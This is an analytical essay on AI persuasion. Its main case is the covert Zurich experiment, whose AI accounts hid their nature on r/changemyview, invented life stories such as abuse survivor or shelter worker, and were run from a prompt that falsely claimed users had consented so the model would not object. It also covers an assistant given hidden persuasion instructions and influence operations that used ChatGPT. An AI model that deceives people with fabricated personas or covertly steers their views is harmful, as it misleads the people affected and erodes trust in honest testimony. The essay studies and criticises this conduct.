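Foote and colleagues' chatbots told Reddit users that they were chatbots, but a team from the University of Zurich hid that its accounts were run by AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used these accounts on r/changemyview, where people invite strangers to argue with them, and counted how often a poster credited one with changing their view. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that the accounts succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish a full paper, so outsiders have to judge the result mainly by the abstract, the planned prompts and an archive of the comments.

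### What a delta records

The rules quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) require people who post on r/changemyview to hold the view themselves, be open to changing it and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Direct replies must challenge some part of the view. Tan and colleagues note that a program confirms each delta, which marks a reply that changed the poster's view, and ranks users by how many they have collected, so a delta is also a small reward.

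A delta can mean several things. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view, modify it, or only acknowledge a good point. In an example from the Zurich abstract, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. They gave one delta to a reply for raising factors they had ignored, and another to the argument that all teachers should earn competitive pay. They did not say in either case that they had dropped their proposal, and on a slider from 0 to 100 they might have moved five points or none.

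This looseness would favour the AI if chatbots were especially good at earning small concessions. Otherwise it may not, since posters can be just as generous to people. Freeborn and colleagues analysed older discussions between people on the forum and found that replies that conceded a point or built rapport were more likely to win a delta, while replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to. This could be because a friendly manner persuades, because posters repay courtesy with a delta, or because challengers are more conciliatory with posters who are already wavering.

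### Sixteen drafts for every reply

The team's software first screened out posts that required knowledge from after 2023, which the models lacked. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

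For every post, the software generated 16 drafts. Another model compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until only one draft was left. A researcher checked that draft, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

| Replies | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among frequent commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th |
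| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The personalized and generic replies differed by about two deltas, which is too few to show that the profiles helped. The profiles may still have some use, because some of the guesses about posters may have been wrong. In controlled debates, personalization also produced at most a small gain.

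### The posts that disappeared

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the percentages above come from only 478 of them. The researchers dropped the other 583, or 55 percent, because those posts had since been deleted.

Dropping deleted posts probably removed more failed attempts at persuasion than successful ones. Posters who never answer their challengers, or who turn out to be unwilling to reconsider, award few deltas, and they risk having their posts removed for breaking the forum's rules. Others may delete their posts because the replies embarrassed them.

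The abstract gives rates without counts, but if the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas, a pooled rate of 14.6 percent. On the pessimistic assumption that all 583 dropped posts were failures, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6 percent, which is less than half the pooled rate but still more than twice the human baseline.

This lower bound assumes that no deleted post produced a delta for the AI, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. Comparing it with 2.7 percent also assumes that the human baseline includes comments on deleted posts, but the researchers don't report whether it does. If they left deleted posts out of both calculations, the human rate is also too high, and correcting both might leave the ratio about the same.

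The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 percent. These totals suggest that the lower bound is too low, since the accounts evidently won dozens of deltas beyond the 70 or so in the analysis. But they are a poor check on the published rates, because they may include follow-up comments in the same thread and the accounts were active in more threads than the abstract covers. The team may have written the abstract while the experiment was still running.

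### Which humans the AI beat

The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply, but they did not randomize between AI and human replies. Human users chose which threads to join and when. The comparison between AI and people that made headlines is therefore observational.

One problem is that the team's averaging could make the AI accounts look more persuasive than they were. The human baseline pools all direct replies to posts, so threads with many replies count for more, whereas the AI accounts, according to the abstract, replied once to each post. Suppose one thread has 4 human replies and another has 46, and each poster awards one delta to a human reply. The pooled human rate is 2 out of 50, or 4 percent. If an AI account adds one reply to each thread and does exactly as well there as the average person, its chances of a delta are 25 percent in the first thread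 and about 2 percent in the second, an average of nearly 14 percent. The AI would appear more than three times as persuasive as people without doing better than them in either thread.

Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the real gap arose this way, but the human rate clearly depends on which comments are included. In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) counted 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts from the forum, of which 38,165 (1.0 percent) won a delta. The poster answered another 504,550 comments without awarding a delta. If only comments that the poster answered count, the human rate is 7.0 percent.

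The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, which partly avoids the problem. The personalized replies did better than 99 percent of these users, and better than 98 percent of a smaller group who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But these rankings still depend on leaving out deleted posts. If all of those posts are counted as failures, the personalized rate falls to about 8 percent. This is slightly below the community-aligned rate of 9 percent, which ranked at the 88th percentile of frequent users and the 75th of the experienced ones. On that assumption, the best AI condition would still do better than most of these users but would not rank near the top.

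The AI's speed does not seem to fully explain its results. It usually replied within minutes, and human challengers who reply early win more deltas, but the researchers report that their results held after they adjusted for the time between the post and the reply.

The 16 drafts gave the model a different kind of advantage, since few people write 16 replies to a stranger and have someone else choose the best. A similar method made Hackenburg's political chatbots more persuasive, so the Zurich figures probably overstate how well a model's first attempt would do. But someone running covert accounts could easily use the same method, so the selection is not a flaw when estimating what such a person could achieve.

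In the blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the planned prompts, which barred the model from lying about facts and real events but allowed it to "make up a persona" and describe that persona's past experiences. He points out that the experiment may therefore have compared debaters who can make up their life stories with debaters who mostly stick to the truth, whether or not a machine does the writing. If Ana posted about the hostel, an honest neighbour could offer only their own experience, while a covert account could claim to have lived next to a hostel, worked in one or slept in one, depending on what she had written.

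Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, suggest that some of the people the AI persuaded may have been AI accounts. The "human" baseline may also have included AI-written comments. There is no evidence of how common either was, and the two could bias the result in different directions.

The AI replies probably won deltas more often than typical human replies to similar posts, but "three to six times" is not a reliable estimate of the advantage.

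### The forum's style on a different model

The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the generic ones. But the researchers changed the model along with the style, so we can't tell whether sounding like a member of the group helped, hurt or made no difference.

All the community-aligned drafts came from one specially trained version of GPT-4o, while the generic and personalized drafts came from a mix of ordinary GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The tournament therefore had more varied drafts to choose from in the generic and personalized conditions, and some of the best may have come from Claude or Llama. The extra training may also have made GPT-4o argue less well, apart from any effect on style, as seemed to happen when Cima and colleagues trained a model on Reddit conversations.

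Short replies may have hurt Cima's trained models, but they are less of an explanation in this experiment. Three quarters of the comments in the public archive were about 200 words or longer, so the community-aligned ones can't all have been short.

This condition did not vary group membership either. All the accounts looked like ordinary users of the forum, so the generic replies also had any benefit that comes from passing as a fellow member. The researchers tried to vary how closely the writing resembled comments that had succeeded before. To find out whether that resemblance helps, they would have needed to compare the same GPT-4o with and without the extra training, using the same number of drafts from each. Testing shared identity would take another comparison, between accounts that say they are regulars and accounts that say they are new to the forum or are AI.

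### What the accounts said about themselves

After the experiment came to light, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They used a language model to label each comment for the identities it claimed, the kinds of authority it appealed to, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the poster.

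The accounts adopted an identity, such as an immigrant, a lawyer or a survivor of abuse, in 43 percent of their comments. They appealed to personal experience in 65 percent, sometimes without claiming an identity. They cited outside sources such as laws or studies in 75 percent and disagreed with the poster in 93 percent. They claimed formal credentials in only 4 percent.

Some of these figures are less informative than they look. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster, so an account that follows the rules will nearly always disagree. The accounts also conceded something or partly agreed in 73 percent of comments, so at least 66 percent contained both agreement and disagreement. These comments used the common tactic of granting a point before disputing the rest, which fits the pattern Freeborn and colleagues found in successful human replies.

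Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the accounts referred to identity in over two-thirds of comments. That figure includes "identity targeting", which they define as references to characteristics of the other person. But their examples include remarks about teenagers, American tourists and Abrahamic faiths, which are groups that merely came up in the discussion, so the 43 percent figure for adopted identities is more informative. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors.

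The archive can't show which of these tactics won the deltas. The release doesn't identify the model or condition that produced each comment, and the 43 percent may average over large differences between them. The tactics also overlap heavily. A typical comment might disagree, cite a study, mention an experience and grant a point, so its delta can't be credited to any one of them. And because 93 percent of the comments disagreed, only about a hundred without disagreement are available for comparison.

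Matching every comment to its delta wouldn't show whether invented testimony persuades either. An account tends to claim an identity that fits the thread, such as a survivor in a thread about sexual violence or a teacher in one about schools. If the invented survivors won fewer deltas, that might only mean that people who post about sexual violence are harder to persuade. The archive also leaves out the drafts that the judging model rejected in the tournament, which further complicates any comparison. To test the effect of invented testimony, a researcher would have to randomly allow or forbid it in replies that were otherwise alike.

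Jaidka and Ahmed compare the covert accounts with people by drawing on earlier studies of the forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. They conclude that the accounts argued in an unusually authoritative and adversarial way. The difference in authority claims is large enough that it is probably real, but those studies sampled and labelled comments differently, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that no one has yet compared the accounts' comments with human replies in the same threads.

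### Human and AI replies to the same posts

Such a comparison exists for older models. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) took 13,498 social and political posts that people wrote on the forum before 2016. For each post, they compared the most and least upvoted direct replies with replies from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models received the post and the sentence "You have one chance to change my view."

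Software that scores arguments rated the AI replies as more logically sound, better justified, more openly respectful and more positive in tone than people's replies. People used a more varied vocabulary, expressed more negative emotion, referred more to other participants and more often asked the poster to justify something. The AI replies were also closer in style to the original post than people's replies were, and they resembled one another more than they resembled anything a person had written. Because the scores came from software, they show that the models produce textbook arguments, which may or may not persuade a particular poster.

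In a companion study, *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) used software to label the social signals in the same kinds of reply. Nearly every AI reply expressed what they call trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Delta-winning human comments rarely did. Those comments conveyed knowledge (84 percent higher odds) and similarity, meaning shared interests or outlooks (58 percent higher odds), more often than unsuccessful ones. The AI replies conveyed less of both than the winning human comments.

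The researchers showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a delta-winning human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5. In 83 cases, the majority picked the AI's reply as more likely to change the poster's view, even though these older models' replies had plenty of stock sympathy and perhaps too little information to succeed if posted. Like the raters in Cima's study, the crowdworkers were guessing about somebody else's mind, but they were also more likely to agree with the AI's reply themselves. The reassuring phrase may have had no effect, and people may simply have liked the tidy argument that followed it.

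Dönmez and colleagues could tell human from AI replies with about 99 percent accuracy by combining measures of style and argument quality, but the Zurich team reports that users never raised the suspicion that its comments came from an AI. These findings are compatible because the detector learned from thousands of labelled examples of older models that all had the same simple prompt, while the Zurich accounts used newer models, told personal stories and went through a selection process. A similar detector was only 88 percent accurate on forum comments from a wider range of models. Reddit did remove 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, but it is unclear when this happened or what gave them away.

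### The moderators' case and the researchers' defence

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, that the accounts had impersonated vulnerable people, and that posters had been profiled. According to The Decoder, the moderators also argued that the researchers had added personalization without a new ethical review.

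Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the researchers apologized for breaking the rule on AI comments but defended the experiment. They said the question was too important to leave unstudied and that labelling the comments would have made the study unfeasible. They described the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, and said they had checked each comment for harm.

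The Zurich team's argument about realism had some merit. The moderators mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unwitting people. But such a test relies on raters, and onlookers' ratings are a doubtful guide to whether the person who holds a view will change it. Foote and colleagues had shown that researchers can work with Reddit's moderators and recruit consenting users, but few of the people they invited accepted. A study with consent would therefore have told the Zurich team less about typical posters.

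The rest of the defence is weaker. People who ask for arguments have not agreed to be told invented life stories. The prompts allowed these false biographies, and the check for harm did not stop them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for guessing posters' characteristics, which even told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data." This was false, and was apparently meant to stop the model from objecting.

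The university's position changed over several days. In its first response, which the moderators published, the university said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said the project had yielded important insights, the risks were minimal, and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The committee now planned to conduct stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities before similar experiments. The researchers decided not to publish.

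Nobody seems to have measured the harm that the university called minimal. The team reported no follow-up with the people its accounts had replied to, so it could not know how, for instance, an abuse survivor felt on learning that a supposed fellow survivor was a program. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, and that people have to be informed about its risks "even if those risks are low." By her reasoning, minimal risk would not have excused the secrecy.

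Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The company banned the accounts and said it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) adds that the researchers later apologized and that Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human. A Zurich data protection official, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations of data protection law, particularly in the profiling of users.

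### Testimony with no witness

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment in which one of the experiment's accounts said "I work at a domestic violence shelter". Readers can't check a statement like this because users of r/changemyview are mostly anonymous. They accept it because most people don't invent a job to win an argument. Such statements are useful because what people say depends on what they have seen.

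An invented witness's account has no connection to what really happened. Suppose someone tells Ana that they lived beside a hostel for ten years without a burglary. If true, this tells her something about one hostel, but she learns nothing if a program made it up to support an argument, since it would have written the same thing about a hostel with fifty burglaries next door. A made-up statistic is just as worthless, but Ana can ask for its source, whereas she can't politely ask a stranger to prove that they were abused.

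Pretending to belong to a group also misleads people about the group. One account wrote "as a Black man" and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. A white reader might take this as evidence that Black Americans are more divided over the movement than he had thought. The experiment with chatbots that claimed a party affiliation suggested that people give special weight to dissent from inside a group, which is a reason to fake it.

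The invented trauma was also meant to support the argument. In a thread about sexual violence against men, an account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape said he was not especially traumatized and was tired of hearing demands for equal attention to men. A real survivor reading this would have thought that a man with the same history considered the matter fairly minor. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the experiment wronged the groups the AI misrepresented, as well as the forum and the research community.

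Readers who learn about such accounts can protect themselves by giving less weight to all personal testimony. This harms honest witnesses the most, particularly those whose experiences are unusual and already hard to believe. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's report that they change their mind only when they sense they are talking to a person, and would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments were common. This is one anonymous remark, and people don't always react as they predict. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, had the same worry about the whole forum. She asked whether it could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were arguing with each other.

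The forum still had about 1.1 million weekly visitors in March 2026, but that doesn't show whether people there still believe one another. A better sign would be whether deltas for comments that rely on personal experience have fallen since April 2025 relative to deltas for comments that rely on sources anyone can look up.

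## Persuasion outside experiments: everyday chatbot use and online forums

People who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to argue with them, and people in most chatbot experiments are paid to discuss a topic that researchers chose. In everyday use, though, Ana might ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a letter and go for months without mentioning the hostel. Even a chatbot that could win her over in ten minutes can't do so if they never discuss it.

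### An assistant with hidden instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa while answering questions about baseball and sinus treatments. People fear that AI companies could change an assistant's instructions to steer what millions of users believe, and Velez and colleagues cite this incident as a blatant example. Their field experiment on universal basic income tested a subtler version of such steering.

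The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The main experiment included 3,160 of the people who enrolled. They first spent four weeks getting used to the assistant through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks.

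For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

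The hidden instructions were deliberately mild. The assistant could bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the person was already discussing a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because many everyday subjects lead to it and because few Americans seem to have firm opinions about it.

| | Hidden instructions, eight weeks | One open conversation |
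|---|---|---|
| Effect on views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Net share moved to the assigned side | 1% | 21% |
| Typical length of the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in how much it seemed to be trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test planned in advance, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew over time.

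### Few openings, and short ones

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instructions group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the assistant's home page for all three groups. By the end, 40 percent of the hidden-instructions group had still never seen the assistant mention basic income, and it had come up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

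The assistant would have had even fewer chances on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. At 5.75 percent, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a political one about every twelve days, but a few very political users may account for many of the political conversations.

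Conversations that missed the topic explain only part of the small effect. The hidden instructions made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the instructions affected people only through such conversations, the effect among those who had one was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

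The most likely reason is that everyday use gives a chatbot little opportunity to persuade, even when the subject comes up. Someone who asks for help with a household budget wants a budget, and may read two sentences about basic income without thinking about them. In the open conversation, people had to respond to arguments about the policy, and the chatbot could answer their objections. An opportunity to persuade therefore requires that the subject comes up and that the person is willing to keep discussing it.

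The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation. Its participants rated basic income immediately afterwards, while people in the hidden-instructions group might have seen the assistant's last remark weeks before giving their rating. In the large study of British political issues, the effect of a conversation had shrunk to about 40 percent of its original size after a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14, only twice the estimate for people who had received the hidden message. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden instructions had so little effect. As a result, nobody knows how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

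People who gave the assistant more openings to persuade them weren't measurably more persuaded. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

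A pilot on the same platform shows that hidden persuasion can work when people spend time on the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so they had a reason to keep talking about it. The assistant had secret instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

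A company could try to increase the effect by having its assistant raise a subject more often, but users might notice. Even the mild instructions made people rate the assistant as slightly more biased and say they were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it (about 0.1 SD each). They didn't send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped using the assistant.

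### Why familiarity may still matter

The experiment can't show whether people's trust in a familiar assistant makes it more persuasive, because familiarity didn't vary between the groups. All three had the same four weeks to get used to the assistant.

The comparison with the open conversation doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity either. That conversation took place in the final survey, with an unfamiliar chatbot that argued at length, whereas the familiar assistant made only brief remarks. The difference between their effects therefore reflects length, openness and timing as well as familiarity. An assistant that people had used for months might have been more persuasive than the survey chatbot if both had argued at the same length.

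The hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.060 SD among participants who already trusted the assistant and by 0.021 SD among those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways. Trust also rose only slightly over the four weeks, from an average of 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. People who have confided in the same chatbot for a year might respond quite differently.

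The experiment also did not vary empathy or shared identity. Either might keep people talking to a chatbot longer or make them more likely to ask it a political question. Both could therefore increase persuasion by giving the chatbot more opportunities to persuade, even if they didn't make political conversations more persuasive once they had begun. Most laboratory experiments would miss this effect because they assign the topic and pay participants to stay.

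### Reaching people and persuading them

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps. A person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies this distinction to chatbots. In its simplest form:

effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × average effect on those who do

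The paper reports a real recruitment attempt, in which researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each conversation had the effect the paper assumes, a lasting 5-percentage-point rise in support for a policy, the campaign would gain 73 × 0.05, or between three and four supporters.

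Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would bring this to about seven. If one in ten people who saw the offer had talked with the original chatbot, the campaign would have gained about 41. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that digital messages in general differ much more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person.

Multiplying the two numbers can be misleading if they come from different kinds of people. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. An effect measured in paid participants may therefore be larger than the effect on people who discuss politics with chatbots in everyday life.

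This problem affects the framework's best-known result, that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites nearly the same range as a sign that persuasion has become cheap, at least in theory. But the framework's researchers assumed that chatbots would be as persuasive in real life as in their experiments, while video advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their experimental effect. That was the lowest figure given by the 12 experts they surveyed. The median was 14 percent, which would put video advertising at about $7 per persuaded voter. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. Simon concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

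People who start a thread on an online forum expect replies and will probably read them, so a commenter can reach them without advertising. Other readers, who vastly outnumber the posters on a large forum, can scroll past a long comment. A covert account could therefore reach a few people very reliably but still have little effect on the community as a whole.

### AI posts and summoned assistants

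Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems write a growing share of social media posts, including posts in political forums, and that users bring them into political debates.

Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, which can distort estimates of how many forum posts AI wrote, especially when such posts are rare. Suppose AI writes 5 percent of a forum's posts and a detector classifies 88 percent of both human and AI posts correctly, the accuracy one detector achieved on forum comments from a range of models. It would correctly flag 4.4 percent of all posts as AI-written and wrongly flag another 11.4 percent, for a total of nearly 16 percent, about three times the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but those may change as new models appear and people pick up phrases from chatbots.

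Even an accurate count of posts containing AI-written text wouldn't show how many came from covert AI accounts. If Ana writes down her objections to the hostel and has a chatbot tidy the wording, the text is partly AI-written, but the opinion and the details about her street and the break-ins are her own. Her neighbours still learn what a fellow resident thinks. A detector might give the same score to a post by a program that only pretends to be a resident.

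A count of posts also doesn't measure influence. AI accounts could write a tenth of a forum's comments but get far less than a tenth of its readers' attention. If they usually replied first, they could have more than a tenth of the influence, since early challengers on r/changemyview win more deltas.

Users can also summon an assistant deliberately. On X, people tag Grok under a post to ask whether a claim in it is true, and Grok answers in the thread. Hackenburg and colleagues cite several studies of this habit, including one about the 2025 Portuguese elections. The user's question gives Grok an opening that the assistant in the basic income experiment rarely found, and everyone can see that the answer comes from an AI.

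People in a thread also often ask chatbots about facts, and chatbots have changed people's minds about facts without claiming to share their identity. But chatbots lack other advantages in a thread that they have in experiments. They usually post one short answer rather than hold a conversation, and the person they contradict may not have wanted it. If a neighbour asks an assistant to check Ana's claim about burglaries, she may think the neighbour is using it against her, and conceding would mean losing an argument in public. Onlookers have less at stake and might be easier to persuade. To test this, researchers would need to measure the views of the person who asked, the person contradicted and the onlookers separately.

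An assistant that users summon into a thread could also spread its maker's bias to many readers at once. But its answers are public, so users can compare them and complain, as they could when Grok kept bringing up South Africa. Bias is much harder for them to spot in other people's private conversations.

### Two influence campaigns

Covert political campaigns provide some evidence of how AI-written material does among people who haven't agreed to listen. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) summarized the findings for the news site The Record in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

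The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

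The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These comments appeared to attract few likes, views or replies.

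The operation's articles appeared in outlets with large audiences, while its comments were mostly ignored, plausibly because the articles benefited from the outlets' readership and credibility, which comments from unknown accounts lacked. But the articles also differed from the comments in length and purpose, and OpenAI didn't report how many people read them.

Neither campaign shows how much people's views changed. An official denial means a claim had spread far enough to worry someone, and people may share claims they already wanted to believe. The campaigns also provide little evidence about conversation, where chatbots have done best in experiments, because ChatGPT mostly helped with forgery, editing and office work. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled those from before AI.

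### Is real-world persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, the effects would be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending but did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent responded. OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

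Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas people elsewhere can ignore it. The basic income experiment supports this explanation well because it drew its groups at random from the same pool of participants. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed one group's views, while a single open conversation changed another group's views much more.

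The election results are much weaker support. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots. The parties also didn't choose their spending at random, and many other things affect elections and polls. Even a very persuasive texting chatbot could have had an effect too small to detect. If it messaged 100,000 voters and 1.7 percent answered, it had 1,700 conversations. If it won over one in ten of those people, the campaign gained 170 votes, or 0.17 percent of the voters it contacted, which can't be distinguished from a four-point polling error. The low response rate is good evidence that the chatbot had little effect on the election, but not that it failed to persuade those who answered.

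The October report also weakens Tadepalli's case on foreign influence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. If this is the same scale, at least one recent operation spread much further than the early ones. But the scale measures spread rather than changes of opinion, and the operation relied heavily on human employees and forged documents.

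The evidence could also mean that covert influence is common but hard to observe. People notice only the bots that fail to pass as human, so the ones they notice on Twitter are probably among the clumsiest. The earliest article that OpenAI traced to the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before the company described the operation. OpenAI can investigate only the use of its own products, and an operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. The University of Zurich team reported that its accounts argued with users on r/changemyview for months without anyone saying they suspected the accounts were AI.

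Small effects would be hard to detect even if researchers could identify every covert account. Velez and colleagues knew who had received hidden instructions and surveyed 2,566 people, yet could barely distinguish the effect from zero. Someone who only observes a forum has no comparison group, so they can't tell whether opinions changed because of AI comments, the news or other members.

This reply shows that undetected influence is possible, but it isn't evidence that such influence exists, and it is less convincing the larger the supposed effect. If covert accounts were changing most of a forum's opinions, some members would probably notice their friends repeating the same new arguments, and a few operators would probably boast about the work or leak it.

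Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the laboratory results, and guesses, with moderate uncertainty, that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Linch also considers the covert Reddit experiment realistic in one respect, because anyone using AI to manipulate a forum would probably lie as freely as those accounts did. The experiment is the main exception to Tadepalli's claim that nobody has seen AI persuade people in real-world settings. Its participants were unpaid and chose their own topics, and the AI comments probably won deltas more often than typical human ones. The participants had also come to have their views challenged, so the result fits Tadepalli's explanation better than the claim that real-world persuasion is missing.

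Hidden persuasion would be easier for the public to detect in a company's assistant than in a forum account. Velez and colleagues point out that any bias in a company's assistant has to appear in its answers, so outside auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for changes. No such test exists for a forum account, because its operator decides when it posts and who it replies to.
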